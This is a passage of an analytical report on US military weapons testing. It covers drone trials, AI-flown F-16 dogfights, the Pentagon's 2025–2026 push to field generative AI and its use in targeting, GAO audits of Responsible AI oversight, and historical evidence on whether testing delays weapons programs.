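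Anduril's performance figures for Ghost X, a small reconnaissance helicopter, have a similar weakness. The company said that 13 Army units had flown it for more than 1,200 hours in a year, and that one brigade had performed "300 percent more effectively" in an exercise than units without it. Calculating reliability from flying hours also requires the number of failures. The comparison between units could be important, but Anduril's reply, as Chomsky quotes it, does not say how effectiveness was measured or whether the units were otherwise alike.

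Anduril has also learned from combat in Ukraine, where its Altius and Ghost drones struggled against electronic jamming early in the war. The company sent engineers to work alongside Ukrainian units and substantially redesigned Ghost as Ghost X. The redesign was a success for rapid development, and few test ranges could have reproduced Russian jamming accurately. But Ukrainian soldiers were relying on the drones while Anduril was learning, so failures could lead to deaths as well as lost equipment.

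### Whether 85% is good enough

Anduril cited the view that an "85 percent solution" available today is far better than a perfect one that arrives too late. This is often true of cheap weapons, because a commander who loses one drone can send another. A drone cheap enough to risk losing does not need to be as reliable as a crewed fighter.

But somebody still has to find out whether the drone is an 85% solution. If every drone flies once, the average cost of a hit is

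cost per hit = price of a drone ÷ chance of a hit

The Journal put the price of a Switchblade at about $100,000. At that price, a drone that hit its target 85% of the time would cost about $118,000 per hit. Anduril said that jamming had left many drones in Ukraine with hit rates of 10 to 15%. At those rates, the same drone would cost about $670,000 to $1 million per hit, and a commander might do better with a missile. Sending more drones also helps less if the same jamming stops all of them, just as firing more interceptors helps less if they share a flaw.

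A test failure therefore supports the company's case when engineers find the cause, test the repair under equally hard conditions and have few finished drones to repair. It suggests premature buying when the customer has already ordered large numbers or when software cannot fix the fault. A company can fairly ask for patience after a crash if it has called the drone an experiment, but selling the drone as ready for battle tells customers that most of the testing and repair is already done.

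The Altius crashes are hard to judge by these standards. The Air Force had asked for the tests, partly to find faults. But Anduril had already sold Altius drones for use in Ukraine, and Taiwan's army told Reuters that it had received 131 Anduril drones that year. DroneXL (2025) presented a $50 million Altius contract, announced on the day of the crashes, as a sign that the Pentagon kept buying despite failures. The contract covered "testing, training and supportability", so some of the money may have gone toward finding out what was wrong.

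### Stark's attack drone in Britain and Germany

The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Virtus, an attack drone made by the German startup Stark, had missed its target in all four attempts during trials with British and German forces. Stark gave much the same defense as Anduril, saying that crashes were part of how it developed its drones.

Four straight misses are a poor result, but they leave the drone's hit rate very uncertain. A drone that hit half its targets would miss four times in a row about 6% of the time. With 95% confidence, the results rule out only hit rates above roughly 53% under the conditions of those trials, so the true rate could be anywhere from near zero to about half.

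In February 2026 the budget committee of Germany's parliament nevertheless approved a first order from Stark, along with one from its rival Helsing. Buying from two companies limits the damage if one drone turns out to be poor, and months of further development could have improved Virtus. A sensible order would make payment for most of the drones depend on new trials run by the armed forces, with jamming and moving targets, so that the government does not pay for an improvement it has not measured.

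### An engine that has to run for 30 days

Congress took a more careful approach to the Navy's large unmanned ships. The Navy wanted ships that could carry missiles for weeks with few or no people aboard. On an ordinary ship, sailors change filters, stop leaks and restart machinery, but an unmanned ship with a broken fuel pump might drift until another vessel reached it.

Section 122 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021 required the Navy to qualify at least one suitable main engine and one electrical generation system before approving full development of this type of unmanned ship. Each had to run on land for 720 continuous hours, or 30 days, without maintenance or repair. Industry teams later completed 720-hour engine runs.

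The law was strict about what most clearly distinguished these ships from crewed ones. It also required the engine test on land before Milestone B, long before any operational testing, so a failure would delay the program but would not require refitting a fleet.

A single successful run is still less reassuring than it sounds. If failures strike at random and the average time between them is m hours, the chance of getting through 720 hours without one is

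e^(−720/m)

Assuming a constant failure rate, one 30-day run without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, only that the engine averages at least about 240 hours between failures. A second perfect run would raise the figure to about 480. For a 90% chance of completing a 30-day voyage without a failure, the engine would need to average about 6,800 hours. Ship engines' long records in commercial service can help add evidence, but they come from ships with mechanics aboard.

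Running an engine on land also leaves out waves, salt and collisions, and it cannot show whether the ship's software will steer safely. The Navy has since changed its plans, and in August 2025 it began accepting proposals for the Modular Attack Surface Craft, medium and large unmanned vessels that could carry containers, surveillance equipment or weapons. Whatever designs it chooses, the Navy will need to know how long their machinery can run unattended.

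### The X-62A and AI-flown air combat

DARPA and the Air Force added risk gradually when they tested AI in an even more dangerous job, flying a fighter close to another aircraft. Their program, Air Combat Evolution, began with simulated dogfights, in which software from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in August 2020.

The result attracted a lot of attention, but the simulation made the contest easier for the software. The simulation gave it its opponent's exact position, and it took aggressive head-on shots that safety rules forbid in training flights. A real aircraft also responds a little differently from a simulated one, and sensor readings contain errors.

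The next step was the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. AI software first flew it in December 2022, with safety pilots aboard who could take control at any moment. The software flew defensive maneuvers before offensive ones. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles an hour.

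DARPA announced in April 2024 that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. It also said the safety pilots had not needed to switch off the AI during the dogfights. Unlike the F-35's managers, the team used simulation alongside real flights instead of in place of them, and corrected the software when the results differed. It also had only one aircraft to update, so a software mistake did not require repairs to a fleet.

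The flights do not show that the software is ready for war. DARPA did not say who won the dogfights. Even 21 flights without a safety problem would show, with 95% confidence, only that such problems occur in fewer than about 13% of flights. That calculation assumes the software stayed the same, but the team kept changing it, so the early flights provide little evidence about the final version's reliability. The dogfights also took place at close range without live weapons, whereas most modern air combat begins with missiles fired from far away.

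## Generative AI in the Pentagon, 2025 to 2026

DARPA took about three years to move its dogfighting software from a simulator to a close-range flight against a human pilot. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon that it must be able to deploy new commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. These are mostly generative models, which produce text, images or computer code on request. The same model can summarize a supply report and help choose targets for an air strike, so testers who try it on one job learn little about how it will do the other.

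The Pentagon began by using generative AI for office work. In December 2025 Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, a website where military and civilian staff could use a government version of Google's Gemini. A month later he said the site would also offer Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

### The case for speed

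Hegseth set out the wider plan on January 9 in a six-page memo, the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) The memo tells every part of the military to become "AI-first" and describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". Its central judgment is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Researchers normally use "alignment" to mean how well an AI system's behavior matches what people intend, but the memo does not define the word.

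Hegseth had good reason to complain about delays. Before software can run on a military network, an official has to certify that it is secure enough, a step called authorization to operate. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that this can take 12 to 18 months. If a company releases a better model every six months, one that waits 18 months for approval arrives three versions out of date. In the meantime, troops use older software, which also makes mistakes, or do the work by hand. Withdrawing a bad model also costs much less than strengthening an F-35's wings.

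This reasoning works well for tasks whose results people can check before acting on them, such as drafting a travel order, but much less well for tasks where a mistake could kill someone before anybody notices it. The memo sets the same 30-day target for both kinds of task.

### What the memo does to a tester

In the memo, Hegseth calls for the Pentagon to eliminate "blockers" in a sentence that also lists test and evaluation, security authorizations, contracting and hiring. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he meant testing itself is a blocker, and most critics have read it that way. The grammar also allows the reading that something is blocking testing.

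Suppose a tester finds that a new model garbles map coordinates in 2% of reports and asks for two more weeks to find out why. Normally the program would have to show that the model was ready. If officials regard testing as a blocker, the tester instead has to justify the delay without the data that the extra testing would provide.

The list also combines two kinds of approval that Kane and Chaudhry think the Pentagon should keep separate: security reviews, which check whether software would endanger the network it runs on, and performance tests, which show whether the software does its job and how it fails. They would speed up the security reviews, which suit software that rarely changes, but keep the performance tests strict and independent.

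The memo's main tool for removing obstacles is a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory" requirements, meaning the Pentagon's own rules rather than laws passed by Congress. The board cannot waive the laws that require operational and live-fire tests of major weapons, but those laws do not cover chatbot subscriptions. The board can waive the Pentagon's guidance on responsible AI because it is policy rather than law.

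Waivers can be sensible, especially for rules written for tanks, not software. A careful waiver might let 200 people use an untested model for 90 days if they checked every answer. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, told WashingtonExec (2026) that the memo mentions no such compensating controls. The law article *Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026) argues that the memo turns oversight from a baseline into a "negotiable exception".

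The under secretary for research and engineering, who is responsible for the speed of the main AI projects, also oversees the waivers that could make them faster. The under secretary sets up the board, supervises the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs the AI effort, and receives monthly reports on how fast the projects are moving. The memo does not require the board to publish its decisions, and no list of waivers appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board has waived any tests.

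### Thirty days and a usage count

The 30-day target leaves time for many automated tests, because testers can run thousands of questions through a model overnight. It is too short for a field trial like the Army's 2022 comparison of the IVAS headset with existing equipment. The target therefore favors tests of the model alone over tests of the people using it.

GenAI.mil offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. If each company released a new version every three months, testers would receive 12 a year. A team that needed the full 30 days to test each one would have almost no time to study how the models already in use were performing.

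An updated model can make new mistakes even if it makes fewer overall. Suppose an old model gets 50 of 1,000 test questions wrong and its replacement gets 30 wrong. If 20 of those 30 mistakes are on questions that the old model answered correctly, people who had learned where the old model was unreliable will run into errors they do not expect.

The memo requires CDAO to measure each AI system's usage and "mission impact", and makes these measures the main basis for future funding decisions. Usage is worth measuring because people tend to abandon tools that don't help them. But it also rises when commanders make a tool the default, and testers who hold a model back for repairs lower its usage, which could reduce its funding. Mission impact could be a much better measure if it included mistakes, but if it counted only hours saved, people could raise the score by skipping checks.

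The memo calls only two things a "primary procurement criterion": a company's ability to deliver updates within 30 days, and "model objectivity", which CDAO had 90 days to turn into benchmarks. The benchmarks could include factual accuracy, but the memo discusses objectivity mainly as freedom from ideological "tuning". It does not mention the AI ethics principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, as Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) pointed out.

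The January memo does call for continuous field experiments, with feedback "within days not years", and for projects in which failure speeds up learning. IVAS also had frequent trials and plenty of feedback, but no test result would have obliged the Army to stop buying it. The memo does not set such a result for AI.

### The pace-setting projects

The memo also started seven "pace-setting projects". Each has a single leader, and its first users were supposed to demonstrate it within six months, by July 9. Cameron Stanley, who heads CDAO, described the projects to a House subcommittee in May (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). In August, Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*, an article by an organizer of defense industry events, collected what officials had announced:

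| Project | Purpose | What officials had reported |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Find and test new ways to fight with AI | Troops flew four drones at inflatable tanks in January; a larger event was due in June |
| Agent Network | Use AI agents to help commanders manage battles | Announced in June, with three regional commands as partners |
| Ender's Foundry | Improve combat simulations | Aims, and the use of data from live exercises |
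| Open Arsenal | Turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" | Aims |
| Project Grant | Change how the military deters enemies | Aims |
| GenAI.mil | Give three million personnel access to commercial models | More than 1.2 million users |
| Enterprise Agents | Write a playbook for using AI agents in office work | Aims |

Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed the July deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status. This criticism is a little harsh for two of the projects, since Swarm Forge had held a demonstration and more than a million people were using GenAI.mil. The other projects' announcements and aims do not show whether any demonstration took place.

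The Swarm Forge demonstration used four drones, only some of which carried explosives, against inflatable tanks that could not jam them or shoot back. Officials nonetheless called it the "first-ever kinetic drone swarm on U.S. soil".

Agent Network will need the most careful testing. An AI agent is software that carries out a multi-step task by itself, and these agents are supposed to monitor intelligence and offer commanders options within seconds. The Pentagon says they will not make targeting or strike decisions and has promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". In CDO Magazine, Stanley said the system keeps "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". CDAO nevertheless plans to deploy the first "targeting agents" within a year of starting. If an agent selects which options a commander sees, it influences the decision even when the commander makes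 the final choice. Testers would have to compare how well commanders choose with and without the agents' help.

GenAI.mil has a different problem, its size. By May, about 30,000 people had received training, or one for every 40 users. Stanley said staff had deployed more than 60,000 agents on the platform, while an unnamed official told Breaking Defense that staff had created over 100,000 in five weeks. The two figures may cover different things, but nobody could test even 60,000 agents one at a time. The practical alternative is to test the underlying models thoroughly and restrict what an agent can do. Many of the agents presumably do harmless chores, but Stanley also mentioned some that give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict, where a wrong answer stated confidently could get people killed.

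Some officials were working on the problem. In April Robert Malpass, a deputy to Stanley, praised a test team that was "working tirelessly" on how to evaluate AI's safety and reliability. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*, the Defense Innovation Unit also asked companies for an "evaluation harness", software that runs a model through tests and records the results. The unit wanted a harness that could test agents, include human users and keep monitoring a model in difficult conditions. These requirements were sensible, but the Pentagon was still looking for the tools after it had put the models on its staff's computers.

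### The June memorandum

On June 5, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI for the military and the intelligence agencies. It directs agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". It also requires "rigorous" measures, including testing, to make sure that AI systems are reliable and that people can control them. The one-month deployment target that Kane and Chaudhry attribute to the memorandum appears only in Hegseth's January memo.

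NSPM-11 is more specific about testing than the January memo. It defines robustness as the ability to keep performing in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", which is a demanding standard for a weapon. It calls for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. It gave the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. The White House would review the methods before they are published "where appropriate", so they could remain secret.

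Agencies had the same 120 days to revise their buying procedures so they could bring in new models quickly. They therefore had to design the faster process before they had standard tests to include in it.

The memorandum says who should write the test methods, but Kane and Chaudhry object that it neither says which office will run the tests nor provides money for them. The Pentagon's independent test office would be an obvious choice, but Hegseth had cut its staff roughly in half the year before. In the defense act for fiscal 2026, Congress had authorized a testing sandbox and an evaluation team for AI, but Kane and Chaudhry found in August that the Pentagon had missed its deadlines for setting up both. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act, many of them meant to speed adoption.

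The government also took on more responsibility for how its models behave. Hegseth's January memo requires AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted to keep limits on fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk. On May 1 the Pentagon made agreements with eight other companies, including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, to run their systems on classified networks, according to SOFX's *Pentagon Signs AI Deals With Eight Tech Giants for Classified Military Networks* (2026). NSPM-11 then required agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. In October Anthropic asked a full federal appeals court to rehear its challenge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

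An elected government has a strong claim to decide how its military uses a lawful product. But if the seller is not allowed to rule out uses it thinks its model is unfit for, the government has to find out which uses the model is unfit for.

### Maven in the Iran campaign

By then the Pentagon had used generative AI in a war. Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to have software find objects in drone video so that analysts would no longer have to watch it for 16 hours a day. It grew into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence, maps and targeting tools. During Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

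In his May testimony, Stanley said that the question was now "not whether it works" but how to extend it to more than three million users. He reported that Maven had more than 50,000 users, a fourfold increase, and had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets. He said in one passage that it had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and in another that it had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting "from weeks to hours". He may have been describing different tasks, but he did not define either one in the statement.

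These are measures of speed and volume, which both matter in war because a missile launcher may move before a slow staff can approve a strike. Stanley also said that AI can sift through data "often more accurately" than an analyst working alone, but he gave no accuracy or error rate. He also did not separate targets that AI had found from those that people had found and only tracked in Maven.

The most recent accuracy figures Kane and Chaudhry could find are from 2024. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Image recognition has improved since then, so Maven may now match or beat the analysts. The figures cover only object recognition and do not measure how well Claude ranks targets or summarizes intelligence about them.

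The old figures are still useful for showing why speed makes accuracy more important. The number of wrong identifications is

errors = objects examined × (1 − accuracy)

Analysts who examine 100 objects a day at 84% accuracy make 16 mistakes a day, while software that examines 1,000 at 60% accuracy makes 400, or 25 times as many. The software would need to be 98.4% accurate to make only 16.

Not all of those mistakes would lead to strikes, because people are supposed to catch them. Military doctrine requires a positive identification of the target, an estimate of the harm to civilians and a legal review before a commander approves an attack. Whether these checks work at high speed depends on how many people do them. If 50 teams worked for 24 hours on 1,000 targets, each would have 72 minutes per target. Ten teams would have about 14 minutes. Stanley's statement does not include the number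 of reviewers or how often they rejected a target.

People also tend to trust a machine that is usually right, which psychologists call automation bias. In 2003, Patriot air defense batteries operating largely automatically shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Engineers had been testing the Patriot for decades, and it had a much narrower job than a language model. A Defense Science Board task force found that Patriot operators had no way to question the system's output when its assumptions no longer held. Testing the radar alone would not have revealed this problem.

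A test of Maven's image recognition would not catch every serious mistake in a campaign either. During the Iran war, an American strike on a school killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Kane and Chaudhry write that the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a discrete AI error. A realistic test would therefore have to include the databases and the people as well as the model.

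The Pentagon could learn a good deal from the strikes it has already carried out. If investigators picked n of them at random and found the share p in which the original identification was wrong, the 95% margin of error would be about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a sample of 400 strikes, the margin of error is at most five percentage points. Investigators would sometimes struggle to determine what had been in a bombed building, and the sample would leave out targets that Maven missed. The sample would still be far better evidence than a count of strikes.

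Kane and Chaudhry claim that nobody inside or outside the program can say how many of Maven's identifications were correct. Kane has advised Congress and the Pentagon, and Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Outsiders can't be sure of their claim, since the military may have done a secret review. But Stanley was asking Congress to support a large expansion, and a low error rate would have helped his case.

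### GAO's survey of ten projects

In September 2024, GAO began auditing the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" program, which aims to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. GAO published the results two years later in *Artificial Intelligence*. A 2021 memo had defined six "tenets" for the program, covering areas such as oversight, verification and monitoring. The Pentagon also meant the tenets to speed up adoption, because it expected troops to use systems they trusted.

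GAO asked ten military components, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The other seven said someone would, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

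The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying than the missing requirements because commercial models change every few months. A test of one version becomes less informative with each update, and the military would rely on monitoring to notice if a new version had become worse at something.

Other answers were more encouraging. Nine components had set up oversight bodies or started to. Six officials said their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations, as a careful office should. The four offices that had identified none may have had safer projects, or may not have looked as hard.

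Some officials also described practical obstacles. Bot Mutiny reported a Marine Corps response that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and an Air Force response that companies did not disclose enough about their models' data and algorithms. Testers can measure a model's answers without knowing how it works, but if they don't know what data the company trained it on, they may not realize that the data included the test questions.

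Ten projects are too few to describe the whole Pentagon, which had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026 and probably had more. GAO did not pick the ten at random and warned against generalizing from them. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Some projects were at an early stage, and their offices might not have written monitoring plans yet. GAO also asked officials about their own work, and about guidance rather than performance, so a project could follow every tenet and still recognize targets badly.

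The survey ran from June to August 2025, months before Hegseth's strategy. It suggests that some projects had gaps in oversight before the Pentagon decided to go faster, but it cannot show that the strategy weakened oversight.

GAO's findings about the wider program do not depend on the sample. The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the Pentagon did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because its members were busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components said they had run into problems in those months that the council could have helped with. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI assigned 64 tasks to its offices and components, and CDAO's records listed 29 as unfinished in April 2026.

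CDAO was also short of staff. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported that CDAO had filled three of its ten authorized Responsible AI posts as of February. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others while the office was reorganizing. The 378 reported AI uses amounted to 126 for each of the three staff members. That ratio exaggerates their load because the individual components do most of the work on their own projects, but the components were asking for more expert help.

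GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. A GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had agreed by email to both recommendations but had carried out neither by October 22. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding instructions.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon kept adding uses for AI. A week before GAO's report, it launched a pilot program to have AI help manage classified information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). On November 18 it renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, and Stanley announced that "we have moved beyond experimental prototypes" (Soldier Systems, 2026). The renamed office now oversees the Pentagon's unfinished plan for Responsible AI.

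## Which pressures weakened testing, and whether testing causes delay

By late 2026 more than a million Pentagon staff had used generative AI, and officials were still working out how to test it. Earlier programs had weakened their tests in other ways and for other reasons:

| Case | Promise | Source of urgency | What happened to testing | Who found the problem | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergeant York | A new gun about five years sooner than usual | Soviet helicopters | Postponed until after the first orders | Army testers, GAO, the test office | Over $1 billion spent |
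| Bradley | Speed and firepower would make up for thin armor | Little; already in service | Made easier by aiming away from ammunition | James Burton, Pentagon monitors, GAO | Later modifications |
| Ground-based interceptors | A limited defense by 2004 | North Korean missiles, a presidential date | Exempted from some rules; newer version installed before an intercept test | Flight testers | About $1.2 billion to prove and repair the newer version |
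| DARPA's driverless vehicle | 50 kilometers of open country | Japan, dates promised to Congress | Crowded out by rehearsed demonstrations | Its own engineers, visiting researchers | Over $13 million for the first phase |
| F-35 | Early jets would need few changes | Aging fighters, allied orders | Postponed, and partly replaced by simulation | Durability and flight testers | About $1.7 billion in expected retrofits |
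| IVAS | One headset for many jobs | Impatience with slow buying | Main test postponed, a later one canceled | Soldiers | About $1.8 billion spent |
| Replicator | Thousands of drones in two years | China, a public deadline | Some systems chosen unfinished; results secret | People inside the program | About $1 billion budget |
| Generative AI | New models within 30 days | A race with rivals | Internal rules open to waiver | GAO, on oversight only | Unknown |

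The costs are not directly comparable. The figures for the Sergeant York and IVAS are what the Army spent on programs that gave it nothing usable. The figures for the interceptors and the F-35 are estimates for correcting weapons that stayed in service, and Replicator's budget went to drones that may work well. In most of these cases, testing eventually revealed the fault, but only after the government had placed large orders.

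### Enthusiasm, money and dates

Organizational enthusiasm is a shared belief that a weapon will work, strong enough that people discount evidence against it. It is easiest to see at Livermore, which had no production line waiting and no delivery date to meet. Edward Teller's claims about the X-ray laser reached senior officials, but Roy Woodruff's written corrections did not. The F-35's managers showed their enthusiasm less openly, by trusting simulation to replace flight tests before anyone had shown that it could. The Bradley is a poor example of enthusiasm because the Army was mostly defending a vehicle it already owned.

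Budget incentives affected the Sergeant York and IVAS more directly. The Sergeant York's contract offered the Army good prices if it ordered by certain dates, and the Army based the number of IVAS headsets it bought on the money it had that year. The F-35 program cut two test aircraft when its reserves ran low.

Testing is tempting to cut even though it is cheap. Gilmore reviewed 78 programs in *Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition* while he was running the test office. On average, operational testing added 0.65% to the cost of a program, but programs pay for it within a year or two, near the end of development, when managers have little money left to reallocate. For a $10 billion program, testing would cost $65 million, about a third of the budget if the program has $200 million to spend that year.

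Budget incentives explain much less about the 2004 interceptors, which had the president's backing and an exemption from the usual rules. The pressure there came from the schedule. Schedule pressure also drove the 30-day target for AI models and Replicator, for which Kathleen Hicks announced a deadline before anyone had picked the drones. IVAS is a mixed case because the Army sensibly moved its main test when the headset wasn't ready, but kept buying headsets.

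These pressures are hard to separate because enthusiasts often get money by promising a date, as Robert Cooper did at DARPA. Blaming only the schedule would leave out why it was set.

### What GAO found across many weapons

GAO's *Production Of Some Major Weapon Systems Began With Only Limited Operational Test* (1985) covered five weapons that the Pentagon was developing and producing at the same time. They were the Sergeant York, the F/A-18 fighter, the B-1B bomber, an air-launched cruise missile and HARM, a missile that homes in on enemy radars. The services had planned full operational tests of three of them before production, but all five entered production before testers had adequately shown whether the weapons met their requirements in realistic conditions.

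In 1976 the Navy's testers predicted that the F/A-18, a carrier aircraft, "would move ahead whether proper testing had been accomplished or not". In March 1980 they flew a shortened test and reported that the aircraft was too immature for a valid assessment. The Secretary of Defense approved 25 aircraft anyway, and approved full production of the fighter version in June 1981, before the Navy had operationally tested the aircraft aboard a carrier.

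The Pentagon argued that HARM's 13 successes in 18 developmental firings justified some risk. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 47% to 90%. A House committee had earlier refused to pay for the first 80 missiles, saying the wish to start production came from an "artificial" readiness date. Congress also received some misleading information. According to GAO, the Air Force's summary for lawmakers described some cruise missile flights as partial successes although the missiles had crashed.

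The Pentagon agreed that the testing was incomplete, but replied that the weapons were urgently needed, that delay cost money, and that it had almost always limited production until more results came in. Congress itself had set the date for fielding the B-1B bomber, so it was partly responsible for the kind of haste that some of its members complained about.

The damage was sometimes small. The fiscal 1984 budget included $28.5 million for F/A-18 retrofits and other changes, a small sum for a fighter program, and the Navy was still buying newer versions of the aircraft about three decades later.

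A larger GAO review, *Weapon Performance* (1986), drew on 63 reports from the previous 16 years. In 41 cases, officials had approved production before operational testing had started or finished. Tests were unrealistic in 32 cases and short of equipment or other resources in 27. In 22, test reports were incomplete, inaccurate or out of date. Even the test report for the Multiple Launch Rocket System, which the Army had fielded quickly and well, did not properly explain a fault in the ammunition trailer, which tipped over when carrying a full load at normal speed.

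GAO also described a "production imperative", the belief that a weapon must go into production whether or not it is ready. Witnesses at a 1983 Senate hearing had traced it to people who thought testing caused needless delay, officials with reputations at stake, and contractors with profits and jobs to protect. GAO added compressed schedules, so its explanation covers all three pressures. Another cause, according to GAO, was that nobody was clearly responsible for correcting the faults that tests revealed.

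Other reviews show that the problem predated the 1980s and persisted. GAO (1972) examined 13 weapons and found that the services had not tested most of them in time. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) found that in six later programs the Pentagon often changed test plans after approving them, making the tests less realistic in ways that favored the weapon. GAO also reported that between 1985 and 1988 the Navy approved low-rate production of many weapons before completing any operational testing.

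### The problem with studying famous failures

These counts don't measure how often the Pentagon weakens a test. The auditors chose the five weapons of 1985 partly because each overlapped development with production, so the five aren't representative of weapons programs in general. The 63 reports are a poor sample too, since auditors mostly write about testing when they suspect something is wrong. Some weapons may also appear in more than one report; GAO had published three reports on the Sergeant York by early 1983.

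Cases picked because they failed can mislead even if every detail is true. Suppose half of 100 programs were rushed, and 20% of the rushed programs and 10% of the others failed. There would be ten failures among the rushed programs and five among the rest. Someone who studied only the failures would find that two-thirds had been rushed, but would miss the 40 rushed programs that worked.

JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, belongs with those 40. GAO's *Air Force Rationale for JDAM Production Decision* (1997) repeated the auditors' concern that the Air Force might be committing too early. The Air Force had decided to start production in April 1997, although operational testing would not begin until September. Within a few years the kits were a standard American weapon.

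Better evidence comes from looking at every weapon that reached a final test report. In fiscal 2004 the test office sent Congress these reports on 14 systems. It judged two of them ineffective and seven unsuitable. One year is a small sample, but it suggests that the Sergeant York was unusual and that a weapon with bad results more typically did its job but broke down too often.

The famous cases are still good evidence of how tests go wrong, but we can't reliably estimate from them how much an average program gains or loses by hurrying.

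### Whether testing makes weapons late

Critics of strict testing think delay is the greater danger. Thomas Donnelly, a defense analyst, used the Bradley as an example of the harm the test office does. POGO answered that other offices had found the vehicle's problems, in some cases years before the test office existed. Donnelly's example was poor, but delay is a serious concern in wartime.

Suppose a new armored vehicle would save ten lives a month, and a test delays it by three months. The delay costs 30 lives. The test is worth it only if

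chance of finding a deadly fault × lives the fault would cost > 30

If the chance is 20%, the fault would have to kill more than 150 people. For a vehicle built from proven parts, like the MRAP trucks sent to Iraq, waiting to ship until all testing is done could easily be the wrong choice.

In 2011 the Pentagon tried to find out how much delay testing actually causes. Two officials with different interests signed the resulting memo, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Test and Evaluation of Defense Programs* (2011). One was Gilmore. The other was Ashton Carter, the head of acquisition, whose side of the Pentagon had complained that testers added cost and time. Carter's team interviewed senior leaders and found no significant evidence that testers typically did so. Gilmore's staff went through delayed programs one by one. They extended the count that December and again in DOT&E's *Reasons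 Behind Program Delays* (2014):

| | June 2011 | December 2011 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs studied | 40 | 67 | 115 |
| Tests found problems with the weapon | 37 | 56 (84%) | 87 (76%) |
| Trouble carrying out the tests | 7 | 8 (12%) | 26 (23%) |
| Funding, scheduling or management | – | – | 72 (63%) |
| Manufacturing, software or integration | – | – | 61 (53%) |

Most programs had several causes of delay, so the percentages add up to more than 100. According to the June memo, problems with the weapons caused much longer delays than problems with the tests.

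The test office stood to benefit from this conclusion. It saved an early version of its count under a file name that included "TestingDoesntCost ItPays" (DOT&E 2011). Inside Defense noted that the 2014 update could help the office's supporters in an expected fight in Congress over its independence. Carter's agreement is therefore better evidence than another count by Gilmore's staff would be, although interviews with senior leaders are weaker evidence than records of each delay.

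Sorting delays by cause also takes judgment. In December 2011, Gilmore named one program that was late only because of testing, an Army battlefield network whose test was postponed a year because the soldiers assigned to it had deployed. The program was still on the list in 2014, but DOT&E now said that every program with trouble carrying out its tests had at least one other cause of delay.

The cause of a delay is harder to identify when a weapon fails a test that was stricter than necessary. DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays*, an early list of cases, includes a Navy system for finding mines with an unmanned underwater vehicle. The system was supposed to run for 150 hours between serious failures, but the vehicle managed an estimated 20 to 45. In 2010 the Pentagon changed the requirement to 75 hours for the vehicle alone. If 75 hours had always been enough, whoever wrote the original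 requirement caused some of the delay, although the vehicle would have failed the lower requirement too.

The studies also have two gaps that better sorting would not fill. They covered programs that were in trouble, almost all of them late, so they cannot show whether programs with more testing are late more often. They also measured delay against each program's previous schedule. If a manager sets aside 18 months for operational testing from the start and finishes on time, those months don't count as delay, and the studies cannot show whether 12 months would have been enough.

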